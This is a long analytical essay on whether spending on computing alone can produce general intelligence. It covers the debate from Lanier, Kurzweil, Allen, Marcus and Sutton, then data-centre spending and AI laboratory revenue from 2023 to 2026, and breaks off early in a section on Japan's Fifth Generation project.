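# Can spending on computing alone produce general intelligence? The argument from "trillions spent, little usable software"

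## The argument, its history and what it assumes

The argument from "trillions spent, little usable software" is an objection to the idea that enough computing power will by itself produce general intelligence. Technology companies have spent enormous sums on chips and data centres. The objector reasons that if general intelligence required only computing power, this spending should by now have produced a great deal of general, dependable software, but it has produced rather little. The phrase in quotation marks comes from no particular author and summarises a view that people have held in several forms. Critics were already defending versions of it in 2000, before the present AI industry existed, when the hardware in question was the personal computer.

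Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a body of data or earn a reward. For a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, the first and broadest stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers may then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to produce a reasoning model, which is a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. Test-time compute is the compute used for answering rather than training. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Its harness is the ordinary software around the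 model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

Scaling means improving a model with more compute, more data and more parameters while keeping the method much the same. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same result with less compute. Much of the dispute is about which of these is responsible for recent advances.

The rest of the argument depends on what counts as a result. Capability is what a system can do in some attempts, and developers usually report it as an average success rate. Reliability is whether the system behaves consistently, withstands small changes, signals its own likely failures and keeps their harm small. A system that completes a task in seven attempts out of ten is capable of the task, but a user who cannot tell which three attempts failed has to check all ten. Usable software here means software that people keep using for real work without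 having to check every result. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability to do most intellectual work that people do, including work the system was not prepared for. Definitions vary, however. The Guardian journalist Dan Milmo, for instance, ties the term to replacing people in white-collar jobs such as accountancy and law (Milmo, in *'We could hit a wall'*, January 2026), a more commercial standard than most researchers would choose.

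### Lanier and Kurzweil on software that lags behind

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made an early and detailed version of the argument in *One Half of a Manifesto* (2000). He was attacking several beliefs he had met among fellow technologists. One was that Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would speed up improvements in the quality of computer systems as well as growth in their quantity. Lanier saw something closer to a reverse Moore's law, in which programs became slower and more bloated as processors became faster and memory cheaper, until the programs had used up the gain.

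His example was a laptop he owned around 1990, which had a program that indexed his files so that he could search their contents. The indexing took about an hour. Ten years later, on a machine that was larger and faster in every respect, he had to leave it running overnight. Part of his explanation is mathematical: for many algorithms, doubling the size of a problem more than doubles the work. Suppose, for example, that the work grows with the square of the number of files. A disk with 100 times as many files then requires 10,000 times the work, and a processor 100 times faster still takes 100 times as long. Components also improve at different rates, and the capacity of Lanier's disks had grown faster than the speed of the connections to them. He also blamed what he called brittleness, meaning that software breaks before it bends. A large program accumulates old code written by many people,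 small incompatibilities multiply, and programmers hurrying to exploit the next processor have little time to plan for whoever inherits their work.

Lanier concluded that Moore's law would not overcome these problems without intellectual achievements that nobody could yet foresee. He also considered a possible way around them, in which a neural network on an ordinary computer grows so large and fast that it one day rewrites its own operating system. He replied that, in every example we know, things that change quickly do not change very much. Germs, he noted, adapt quickly to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

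A year later, in *The Central Metaphor of Everything?*, Lanier (2001) improved the claim. He now thought that the real division was between systems with simple connections to their surroundings and systems with complicated ones, and that Moore's law helps mainly with the simple kind. The first surgical simulation to reach testable usability took 18 years and required 5,000 patients, whom faster processors could not have supplied.

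Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose books forecast that machines would overtake human intelligence within decades, answered the manifesto in July 2001 with *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001). He agreed that sufficient hardware was a necessary but not a sufficient condition, but disputed that software had stood still. He argued that programs that land aircraft or monitor patients in critical care are complex and seldom fail, and that interfaces feel slow because users keep asking for more functions, which absorb each gain in speed. He also pointed to speech-recognition software, which cost $5,000 and had a vocabulary of 1,000 words in 1985, but by 2001 cost $50, had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and was far more accurate.

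Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, and the price-performance of processors about every year. Over 25 years, those rates would multiply software productivity by about 18 and hardware price-performance by about 34 million. Kurzweil's figures therefore contradict Lanier's suggestion that software was going backwards, but support Lanier's claim that it was falling ever further behind hardware.

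Kurzweil's more important reply to the charge that software is brittle was that programmers need not write intelligence line by line. They can use self-organising methods such as neural networks, whose behaviour grows more complex than anything their designers put in. He cited the brain as evidence that a short specification can produce a complex system, and put the useful information in the human genome at about 23 million bytes, less than a copy of Microsoft Word. He was right to focus on method, but his argument leaves the amount of hardware as one condition among others.

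### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves took up the question in October 2011 in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article for Technology Review. The singularity is the supposed point at which machines become so much more intelligent than people that nobody can predict what follows; Kurzweil expected it around 2045. Allen and Greaves held that running existing software faster would never be enough to bring it about. Someone would have to write smarter software, which would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition that researchers had barely begun to acquire. A blog post, *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), reprints much of the exchange between Allen and Kurzweil.

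They expected that understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. In passages quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of arguments, they wrote that each step deeper into a natural system requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Insights arrive irregularly, and occasionally one forces scientists to reopen questions they had thought closed. Such progress does not follow the smooth exponential curve of chip production.

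AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, later analyzed the article premise by premise in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015). The required software could come from understanding the brain, copying one, or building an equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves thought each unlikely by 2045. The AI Impacts analysis objects that their case is entirely qualitative. They claim that progress is slow and that much remains to be done, but this isn't enough to estimate whether the software will take thirty years or three hundred.

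Kurzweil replied within days, complaining that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, which he wrote partly to answer the charge that hardware grows exponentially while software is "stuck in the mud" (*Kurzweil Responds* (2011)). The objection was evidently familiar by then. He compared the unpredictability of research to that of a gas, in which no one can say where a given molecule will go although the gas as a whole obeys precise laws. When engineers could shrink vacuum tubes no further, the pressure to find a successor rose and the transistor arrived. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a gas has a vast number of molecules, while in 2001 Kurzweil had counted only five such paradigms in a century of computing. In his own account, exponential growth also depends on someone inventing a new technique each time the old one reaches its limit.

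Later developments have weakened Allen and Greaves's premise that better software must come from a scientific theory of cognition. Language models write prose and working code, and their developers built them without first arriving at such a theory. Kurzweil had already remarked in his reply that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. These developments do not affect the claim that better software is necessary and that faster hardware is no substitute for it.

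### Marcus and the half-trillion dollars

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, made the version of the argument closest to the phrase in the title. In February 2025, he estimated in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) that investors had put on the order of half a trillion dollars into the hypothesis that more data and more chips would lead to AGI. He concluded that "pure scaling has not worked".

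Part of Marcus's reasoning dates from his March 2022 essay, *Deep learning is hitting a wall*. Enthusiasm for scaling drew on scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute. Marcus objected that this is error at predicting words, and that getting better at that is not the same as comprehending what the words mean. He also argued that a scaling law is an observed regularity, like Moore's law, and may stop holding at any time. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, publicly mocked him for the essay.

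By 2025 Marcus could also point to Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI had trained with 15 times the compute of Grok 2. When he tried it, the model reported an earthquake in Montana that had never happened and could not label the parts of a bicycle. He also doubted that reasoning models would solve the problem, because developers were demonstrating them on mathematics and programming. In those fields a computer can check answers and so generate verified training data in bulk, but this is not possible for most of what people do.

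The examples are the weakest part of this argument. A model can make foolish mistakes and still be far better than its predecessor, and anecdotes about particular models soon go out of date. Marcus counted the absence of GPT-5 as evidence, but OpenAI released it that August. The point about word prediction is much stronger, because a formula that accurately forecasts one quantity may not forecast another that people care about more.

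Marcus has since changed the argument. Talking to the physicist Brian Greene in World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, he said that most of the progress of the last couple of years had come from something other than scaling. He meant the harness, with its loops, conditionals and program interpreters, which he regards as a renamed form of symbolic AI, the older tradition of explicit rules. In 2025 he complained that the money had produced too little. Here he grants that there has been progress but denies that scaling produced most of it. Either claim could be true without the other, and evidence of impressive new systems would weaken only the 2025 complaint.

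### The bitter lesson

The best-known statement of the opposing case is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. In his account, researchers keep trying to build their own knowledge into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first, but then progress levels off. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses ever cheaper computation for search and learning.

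His cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech-recognition contest. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants who used hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that needed far more computation and far less linguistics. In Go, researchers spent years trying to use human expertise to avoid search. This work proved irrelevant once others applied search at scale and had programs learn from games against themselves.

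Sutton, Allen and Greaves all think the mind is enormously complex. Allen and Greaves infer that it will be a long time before anyone can write software to match it, whereas Sutton infers that people shouldn't try to write it and should build in only the methods for discovering such complexity, leaving the machine to do the discovering. The record of language models since 2019 supports Sutton on this point.

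Sutton does not, however, say that computation is enough. In the passage on speech he writes that cheap computation arrived "and a means was found to put it to good use". People had to devise such means, including hidden Markov models, learning by self-play and the convolutional networks of modern vision, and without them the extra computation would have been useless. Sutton's lesson is about which kind of method researchers should look for, and it assumes that they find one. A 2026 rereading on the economics site Econlib reaches a similar conclusion, that scaling works but its efficiency depends on human insight, much as capital depends on labour. A reader named Brent Buckner objected in a comment that calling for better learning algorithms does not refute Sutton. He is right, and his point considerably narrows the disagreement.

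Sutton's cases may also be unrepresentative, because they have clear scores, such as games won, words transcribed and pictures labelled, which let search and learning use computation well. It is unclear whether the lesson extends to work that is harder to score, which is close to the question Marcus raised about reasoning models. The Econlib article also describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which scale steadily raises average quality, but confident errors persist in the gaps between what a system knows. If Gans is right, scaling could keep improving capability while users still have to check results.

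### Who holds which view

Few people have ever claimed without qualification that computing alone is enough to produce general intelligence. The closest example in Marcus's article is a May 2022 message from Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, who declared, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" But even he went on to list a form of algorithmic progress, making models more compute-efficient, among the remaining tasks.

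LeCun once mocked Marcus, but by 2025 he was arguing publicly that enlarging language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and once among the leading believers in scaling, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Milmo in January 2026 that if AGI requires a fundamentally different approach, enlarging the present one is like trying to reach the moon with taller ladders.

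Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, usually represents the other side. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. This forecast does not commit him to the view that computing alone is enough, since companies such as his pay for researchers as well as chips. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, takes a position between the two. In Milmo's article he said there was a clear possibility that progress would hit an unforeseen difficulty and a financial crash would follow, but he considered this a "minority scenario".

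Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) collected answers from 475 people for a report on the future of AI research, and 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. *Futurism* reported the result under the headline *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*.

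The headline goes further than the respondents did. The question was about current approaches, so someone who expects AGI within ten years from large budgets and one or two new ideas could consistently have answered "very unlikely". The sample also calls for some caution, since about 67% of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% gave corporate research, and about a fifth were students. TechSpot reported the 76% as a share of all 475, but respondents chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied systems, so the 76% is presumably a share of those who picked AGI. AAAI published the report in March 2025, so the answers are old by this field's standards. They are decent evidence that academic researchers then expected new methods to be necessary, but we can't infer much from them about whether large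 spending will succeed.

### The argument in premises

None of these authors sets out the argument step by step. A fair reconstruction would be:

Premise 1: Companies have spent trillions of dollars on computing for AI.

Premise 2: Little usable software has resulted.

Premise 3: If computing alone were enough for general intelligence, more usable software would have resulted by now.

Conclusion: Computing alone is not enough for general intelligence.

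The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 1 needs only minor qualification. Marcus counted half a trillion dollars in early 2025, and the $2.9 trillion Milmo reports is Morgan Stanley's estimate of data-centre spending up to 2028, so "trillions" can easily include money not yet spent. Not everyone spending the money was pursuing AGI, either. The technology analyst Benedict Evans told Milmo that most of the investment is a bet on changes to advertising, search and software, which doesn't require a belief in general intelligence. Premise 2 is a factual claim, and its truth depends heavily on whether one counts what systems can do or only what people can use without checking it.

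The argument depends most on premise 3, which gets the least defence. Even if some amount of computing would be enough, the amount already installed may not be. A believer can always reply that the threshold is higher, and that reply is consistent with the claim. Output may also be low for reasons unrelated to intelligence, since data centres take years to build and firms take years to reorganise their work around a new tool. Usable software is also an imperfect sign of generality, because a company could sell many dependable narrow programs without getting any closer to AGI.

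### Two readings of "alone"

Premise 3 and the conclusion both contain the word "alone", and people who argue about it frequently mean different things.

On the fixed-method reading, the disputed claim is that developers can reach general intelligence by keeping today's method and adding compute and data. Marcus calls this pure scaling, Bader calls it taller ladders, and the AAAI respondents were judging the same claim. Sutton does not defend it, and Kurzweil rejected it in 2001.

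On the whole-budget reading, the argument attacks the claim that a large enough budget, spent on chips and on people who look for better methods, will produce general intelligence. This claim is much harder to refute because it allows for every invention in Sutton's history. Its defender can agree with Marcus that new ideas are necessary and add that the budget is paying for them.

An argument that holds on the fixed-method reading, in which compute grows but methods don't change, does not show that the AI industry's plans are hopeless, because companies also fund research into new methods. Since they spend on chips and research at the same time, total spending and total results don't reveal what either contributed. Disappointing results would count against the whole budget, including research, and impressive results would not show that computing produced them. Testing the fixed-method claim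 requires cases in which compute grew while the method stayed much the same. The two readings are not wholly separate in practice, since researchers need compute to try out new methods, and cheaper experiments often make new methods possible.

### How much low output should change anyone's mind

Since Premise 3 is at best probable, the argument works better as a matter of evidence than as a proof, and a small calculation gives a sense of its strength. The numbers are invented. Suppose someone begins undecided, with a probability of 0.5 that computing is insufficient. Suppose that if it is insufficient, the chance of seeing low output by now is 0.8. If it is sufficient, low output is still quite likely, because of the delays and thresholds above, so let that chance be 0.5. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that computing is insufficient, once output has turned out to be low:

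(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 0.62

So the undecided person moves from 50% to about 62%. That is a real change of opinion, but much smaller than the rhetoric of wasted trillions suggests. The result depends most on the second 0.5, the chance of low output even if computing is sufficient. If that chance is 0.1 instead, the result rises to about 89%.

On the same numbers, high output would lower the probability that computing is insufficient from 50% to about 29%, a larger change than the increase produced by low output. The arrival of usable software would therefore weaken the sceptic's case more than its scarcity strengthens it, unless the sceptic can show that sufficient computing would have produced results quickly.

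## The data-centre build-out of 2023 to 2026: what was bought and what it returns

The argument's first two premises, that companies have spent trillions on computing for AI and that little has come of it, are partly matters of accounting. Between 2023 and 2026, four American companies more than quadrupled their yearly spending on data centres and other long-lived assets. In October 2026 Anthropic, an AI laboratory that rents data-centre capacity, published its accounts for the first time. "Little has come of it" can mean that the systems lose money, that few people use them, or that they are not general. The accounts are much better evidence about profit and use than about generality.

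### What the four largest builders spent

Capital expenditure (capex) is money a company spends on lasting assets such as data centres, chips and power equipment. The table gives it in billions of dollars. The figures up to 2025 come from the companies' results, and those for 2026 come from their October forecasts, which *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists together. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its row adds up calendar quarters. The row also includes equipment on long leases.

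| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Total | 154 | 251 | 413 | 720–740 |

In the third quarter of 2026, the four spent $210 billion by Fitzgerald's count, 84% more than a year earlier. The Financial Times counted $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's Russian-language summary, *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Amazon accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two counts, because Fitzgerald includes its leased equipment.

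If the four companies end the year in the middle of their forecast range, they will have spent about $1.55 trillion since the start of 2023, 47% of it in 2026 and 74% in 2025 and 2026 combined. By the end of September they had spent about $1.33 trillion. So "trillions" still exaggerates what these companies have spent, but "more than a trillion" is accurate. These totals exclude other companies such as SpaceX, which runs the Colossus data centres in Tennessee and planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027.

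Amazon and Alphabet both told investors to expect considerably higher spending in 2027, but neither gave a number. Fitzgerald thinks the four together will probably spend a trillion dollars. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language survey of the results, reports an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion.

### What the totals include

None of these totals covers AI alone. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to AWS, its cloud business. (Fitzgerald puts the AWS share at 73%, but his dollar figures give 65%.) The rest paid for warehouses, delivery and Amazon's other businesses, and even the AWS spending covers storage, databases and websites unrelated to AI. Alphabet uses its servers for Search and YouTube as well as its Gemini models, and Meta uses its servers to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

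The totals also combine training with serving (running finished models for customers), and none of the four companies publishes the split. The argument depends on that split. Money for training and research is a bet on making models more capable, but a server bought because customers are already waiting to use a model is evidence of demand, and it would be odd to count it as a failed attempt at general intelligence.

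In other respects capex understates the spending. Meta will fund only 20% of an expected $41 billion for data centres in Louisiana and Texas, then lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029, so most of the construction cost will not appear in its capex. Alphabet has $924 billion of future purchase commitments. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, and OpenAI to around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Adding these commitments together would count some machines twice, because part of Anthropic's spending will go to Amazon and Google, which will use it to pay for chips.

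Fitzgerald also notes that the four companies' lifetime capex, which goes back to their first offices and warehouses, has passed $2 trillion. They have spent $1.33 trillion of that since 2023, so at least $670 billion predates the present boom.

Gartner (2026), a research firm, forecasts $6.37 trillion of spending on information technology worldwide in 2026. Its forecast for "AI spending" that year is about $2.6 trillion, which people sometimes mistake for the cost of the build-out. Both forecasts add up what vendors sell, including software and consultants' services. An earlier edition of the AI forecast, from September 2025, included almost $300 billion of smartphones with AI features. In the general IT forecast, a server that Amazon buys counts as data-centre equipment, and the fee a customer pays to rent it counts again as an infrastructure service. These totals are a reasonable measure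 of the market, but they don't measure how much computing anyone has built.

### The lag between paying and training

Even the correct total overstates how much computing has had time to produce anything. A company building a large data centre must first secure a site and an electricity supply. Putting up the building commonly takes a year or more, and the chips are installed after that. Training a model then takes months, and testing it takes longer. Delays are common. Microsoft spent about $45 billion in the third quarter of 2026 instead of the planned $50 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

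A data centre that a company began paying for in 2026 therefore usually cannot have trained a model released that year. The quickest builders come close to being exceptions. xAI fitted out its first hall in Memphis in about four months in 2024, but did not release Grok 3, the model it trained there, until February 2025.

If the lag between payment and release is one year, models released by the end of 2026 can have used only the computing that the four companies had bought by the end of 2025. That computing cost $818 billion, or 53% of the four-year total. With a two-year lag, the share is 26%. The sceptic's third premise was that sufficient computing would have produced more "by now", but on these assumptions about half to three quarters of the money was spent too recently to have contributed to those models.

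The lag explains a lack of new models better than it explains a lack of revenue, because a company can have a new server running an existing model within weeks. By the end of 2028, the hardware of 2026 will have had enough time to produce results, and a proponent who then appeals to the hardware of 2028 will have made the claim impossible to test.

### What the laboratories earn

The best evidence on returns comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, filed on 26 October. Auditors must examine the annual figures in a prospectus, but usually not the part-year figures. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) sets out the accounts up to June. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) adds the third quarter, from an amendment of 2 November. The figures are in billions of dollars.

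| Period | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.04 | −0.55 |
| 2024 | 0.39 | −2.98 |
| 2025 | 4.59 | −8.06 |
| January–June 2026 | 16.29 | −0.69 |
| July–September 2026 | 16.96 | −0.57 |

Anthropic took in more in the third quarter of 2026 than in its entire history up to the end of March. Its operating losses have become small relative to its sales, and it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Its net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months is mostly an accounting charge rather than a cost of running the business. Anthropic had issued notes that holders could convert into its shares, and as the company became more valuable, so did the notes, which it had to record as a loss.

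Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47%, and that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. Anthropic blamed its return to a loss mainly on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts. Of its $895 billion in commitments, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total $67.8 billion. Anthropic can pay, since it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September and raised another $81.3 billion from its public offering in November, but its business will have to keep growing quickly to support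 its commitments.

OpenAI publishes no accounts. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI's sales were $5.7 billion, $6.7 billion and $10 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. A Wall Street Journal report (republished as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, 2026) put its annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November. That measure combines active subscriptions with recent usage projected over a year, so it is always more optimistic than past sales. The figure had barely changed in two months and was almost 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook. In September Axios had reported a figure of nearly $70 billion, which is hard to reconcile with sales of $10 billion in the quarter then ending.

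The Journal's sources blamed the stall largely on the weak reception of a new model, GPT-6.2, after its predecessor GPT-6 had sold well. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) makes the same connection. This is a small point in the sceptic's favour, because it suggests that customers do not buy a model simply because a company with a great deal of computing has released it. But two months is a short time, and the outlook OpenAI missed was very ambitious.

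### Cloud revenue and cash flow

Companies that rent out computing account for most of the capex, so their revenue matters as well. 王 reports that in the third quarter of 2026 AWS took in $46.0 billion, up 39% from a year earlier, Microsoft's Azure $33.2 billion, up 48%, and Google Cloud $30.7 billion, up 103%. Their combined revenue rose by about $39 billion. Not all of the growth is due to AI, and some of Google's comes from selling its own chips to other firms, but customers are evidently renting the new capacity. AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion and Google Cloud $11.1 billion.

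Adding these sums to the laboratories' revenue would count some money twice. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion, 55% of its revenue, on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and its suppliers include Amazon and Google. A dollar that a law firm pays Anthropic can appear again as their cloud revenue. Laboratories also pay for some of their computing with money from investors rather than customers, which makes demand for cloud computing look stronger than customers' demand for AI.

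The spending has strained free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capex. In the third quarter, free cash flow was −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet, −$2.1 billion at Meta and $18.6 billion at Microsoft. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that the previous quarter was Alphabet's first with negative free cash flow as a public company. In the first nine months of the year, these four companies and Oracle together generated a record $542.9 billion in cash from operations and spent $556.9 billion on capex, according to a Reuters analysis by Murugaboopathy, *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (2026). This was the first time capex had exceeded operating cash flow in the data, which go back to 2011.

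Negative cash flow doesn't mean an investment has failed. Alphabet spent roughly $33 billion on servers and networking equipment in the third quarter and expects the equipment to last six years, so it must earn about $5.6 billion a year to recover the purchase price, plus enough to cover running costs and a return. If new chips make the old ones uncompetitive after three years, that $5.6 billion doubles. The rating agency S&P expects six large builders, these five and SpaceX, to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by about 2029.

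Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) describes investors who doubt whether "the trillions spent" will pay off quickly enough to justify share prices. They may well be right, but someone could share their doubts about returns and share prices and still believe that the software is excellent.

### What businesses report

Vendors' revenue shows that customers pay for the software, but not what they gain from it. In the 12 months to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000, up from about 950 a year earlier. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as the year before. These figures are strong evidence that customers use the software, but a good deal of the spending could still be wasted, since a company can raise its budget for an experiment several times before deciding that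 the experiment has failed.

Surveys of buyers are less encouraging. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey the consultancy McKinsey published on 25 August 2026, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit was 37%, compared with 39% in the 2025 survey. These figures rely on managers' own answers, and few managers can isolate the effect of one tool on a whole company's profit. Even so, a sceptic would have predicted that use would spread without more firms reporting an effect on profit.

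In October 2026 Gartner released a survey of chief information officers, the executives who run a company's computing. According to the newsletter Big Technology, only 13% thought their organisations had obtained significant or transformational value from AI, and 51% expected AI to raise the total cost of owning technology. The newsletter does not give the number of respondents or the wording of the question. The other 87% would include any executive who saw only a modest benefit.

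The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has a better sample and a plainer question. It asks a very large number of American firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked only about use in producing goods or services, and the share of firms answering yes rose from under 4% in 2023 to around 10%. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover use in any business function, so the jump that followed is not evidence of growth. Under the new wording, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

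Ramp, which provides corporate payment cards, found that 55.9% of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, more than twice the Census share. Ramp's figure is based on payments by its own customers, who are probably keener on new software than most firms. The Census figure gives a shop with five employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000. Neither figure measures how much work the software does. Ramp also found that spending on tokens, the units of text that AI developers charge for, did not grow in August or September.

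### The claim that 95% of projects fail

*The GenAI Divide*, published in July 2025 by the NANDA project at the MIT Media Lab, is the source of the most widely quoted, though now out-of-date, business statistic about AI. It claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four industry conferences. The sample was small, and there is no reason to think it was representative.

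The definition of success causes more trouble. The 5% refers to custom or task-specific tools that had reached production, and a tool counted as a success only if users or executives credited it with a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. About 60% of organisations evaluated such tools and 20% ran a pilot. Of every 20 organisations that ran a pilot, 5 therefore succeeded, a failure rate of 75%. The other 80% of organisations never ran a pilot, so it makes little sense to say they failed.

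General-purpose chatbots did much better in the same study, and about 40% of organisations deployed them. Employees at more than 90% of the companies used personal accounts for work, often without official approval. The study therefore suggests that companies struggled to build AI into their own processes in early 2025, but it is poor evidence that the technology was useless. It also predates most of the revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025.

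### Technologies that pay late

Economists commonly reply to disappointing surveys that new technologies take time to raise productivity. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s, after companies had spent decades buying computers. Electricity had taken even longer, because factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric motors and only later rearranged their buildings to use many small motors.

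Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this observation into a model in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A general-purpose technology requires investment in things that statisticians mostly don't count, such as new procedures and retrained staff. For example, a firm whose 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year might assign ten of them to spend a year reorganising its work around a new tool. Output falls to $9 million while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the firm has gained valuable new procedures. The next year all 100 return to production and, using those procedures, make $11.5 million of goods. Measured productivity rises by 28%, which overstates the improvement because statisticians never counted the earlier investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

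Present conditions fit the early part of the curve reasonably well. In Gartner research cited by Big Technology, 63% of senior procurement leaders expected AI to improve performance substantially within three years, but only 25% had redesigned any roles because of it. Programmers are among the heaviest users of AI, but so far their output of usable software has not grown as much as the amount of code they write.

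Failed technologies also have a disappointing first few years, so the J-curve defence is meaningful only if it identifies evidence that would count against it. The clearest evidence would be firms that finished reorganising several years ago and still did no better than similar firms that hadn't reorganised. A lasting fall in spending by experienced customers would also count, since they know most about what the tools can do. The pause in token spending and OpenAI's flat autumn are slight evidence of such a fall, but spending by Anthropic's customers is strong evidence against it.

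The analogy also fails on how long the equipment lasts. A factory owner who wired a building in 1900 could still use much of the wiring in 1920, whereas Alphabet expects its servers to last six years. If AI takes as long to pay off as computers did, most of the chips from this build-out will be scrap before the benefits arrive. The technology could then prove enormously valuable even if the people who financed its first generation of hardware lose their money.

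### Revenue as evidence of generality

Profits or losses do not show whether these systems are general. Narrow software can be very profitable, as Google's search advertising is, and a general system could lose money for years if its owner charged less than it cost to run.

The scale of the revenue is slightly more informative. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $56 billion in the first nine months of 2026, a rate of roughly $74 billion a year. American employers paid their workers $15.7 trillion in 2025, so the two companies' worldwide revenue is equal to less than 0.5% of American wages. If their systems could already do most office work reliably and without supervision, customers would probably be paying much more for them by now. This is only weak evidence that the systems can't, because competition between laboratories pushes prices down and firms are slow to replace people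 even when they could.

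## Two earlier bets on hardware: Japan's Fifth Generation project and computer chess

Two older bets on hardware are easier to assess than the present boom because they are over. From 1982 Japan's government paid for a new kind of computer that would reason with stored knowledge. The engineers met their speed target, but few people used the software. Over much the same period, faster machines made chess programs stronger by amounts their designers could roughly predict.

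### Japan's plan for a reasoning computer

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project was a programme of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). Earlier generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then much denser chips, but in nearly all of them a processor worked through a program one instruction at a time. MITI wanted a machine with many processors that would work in parallel and draw conclusions from a store of knowledge. According to *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), a committee held well over 100 meetings between 1979 and 1981 before it decided to aim for a prototype with 1,000 processors that could perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second.

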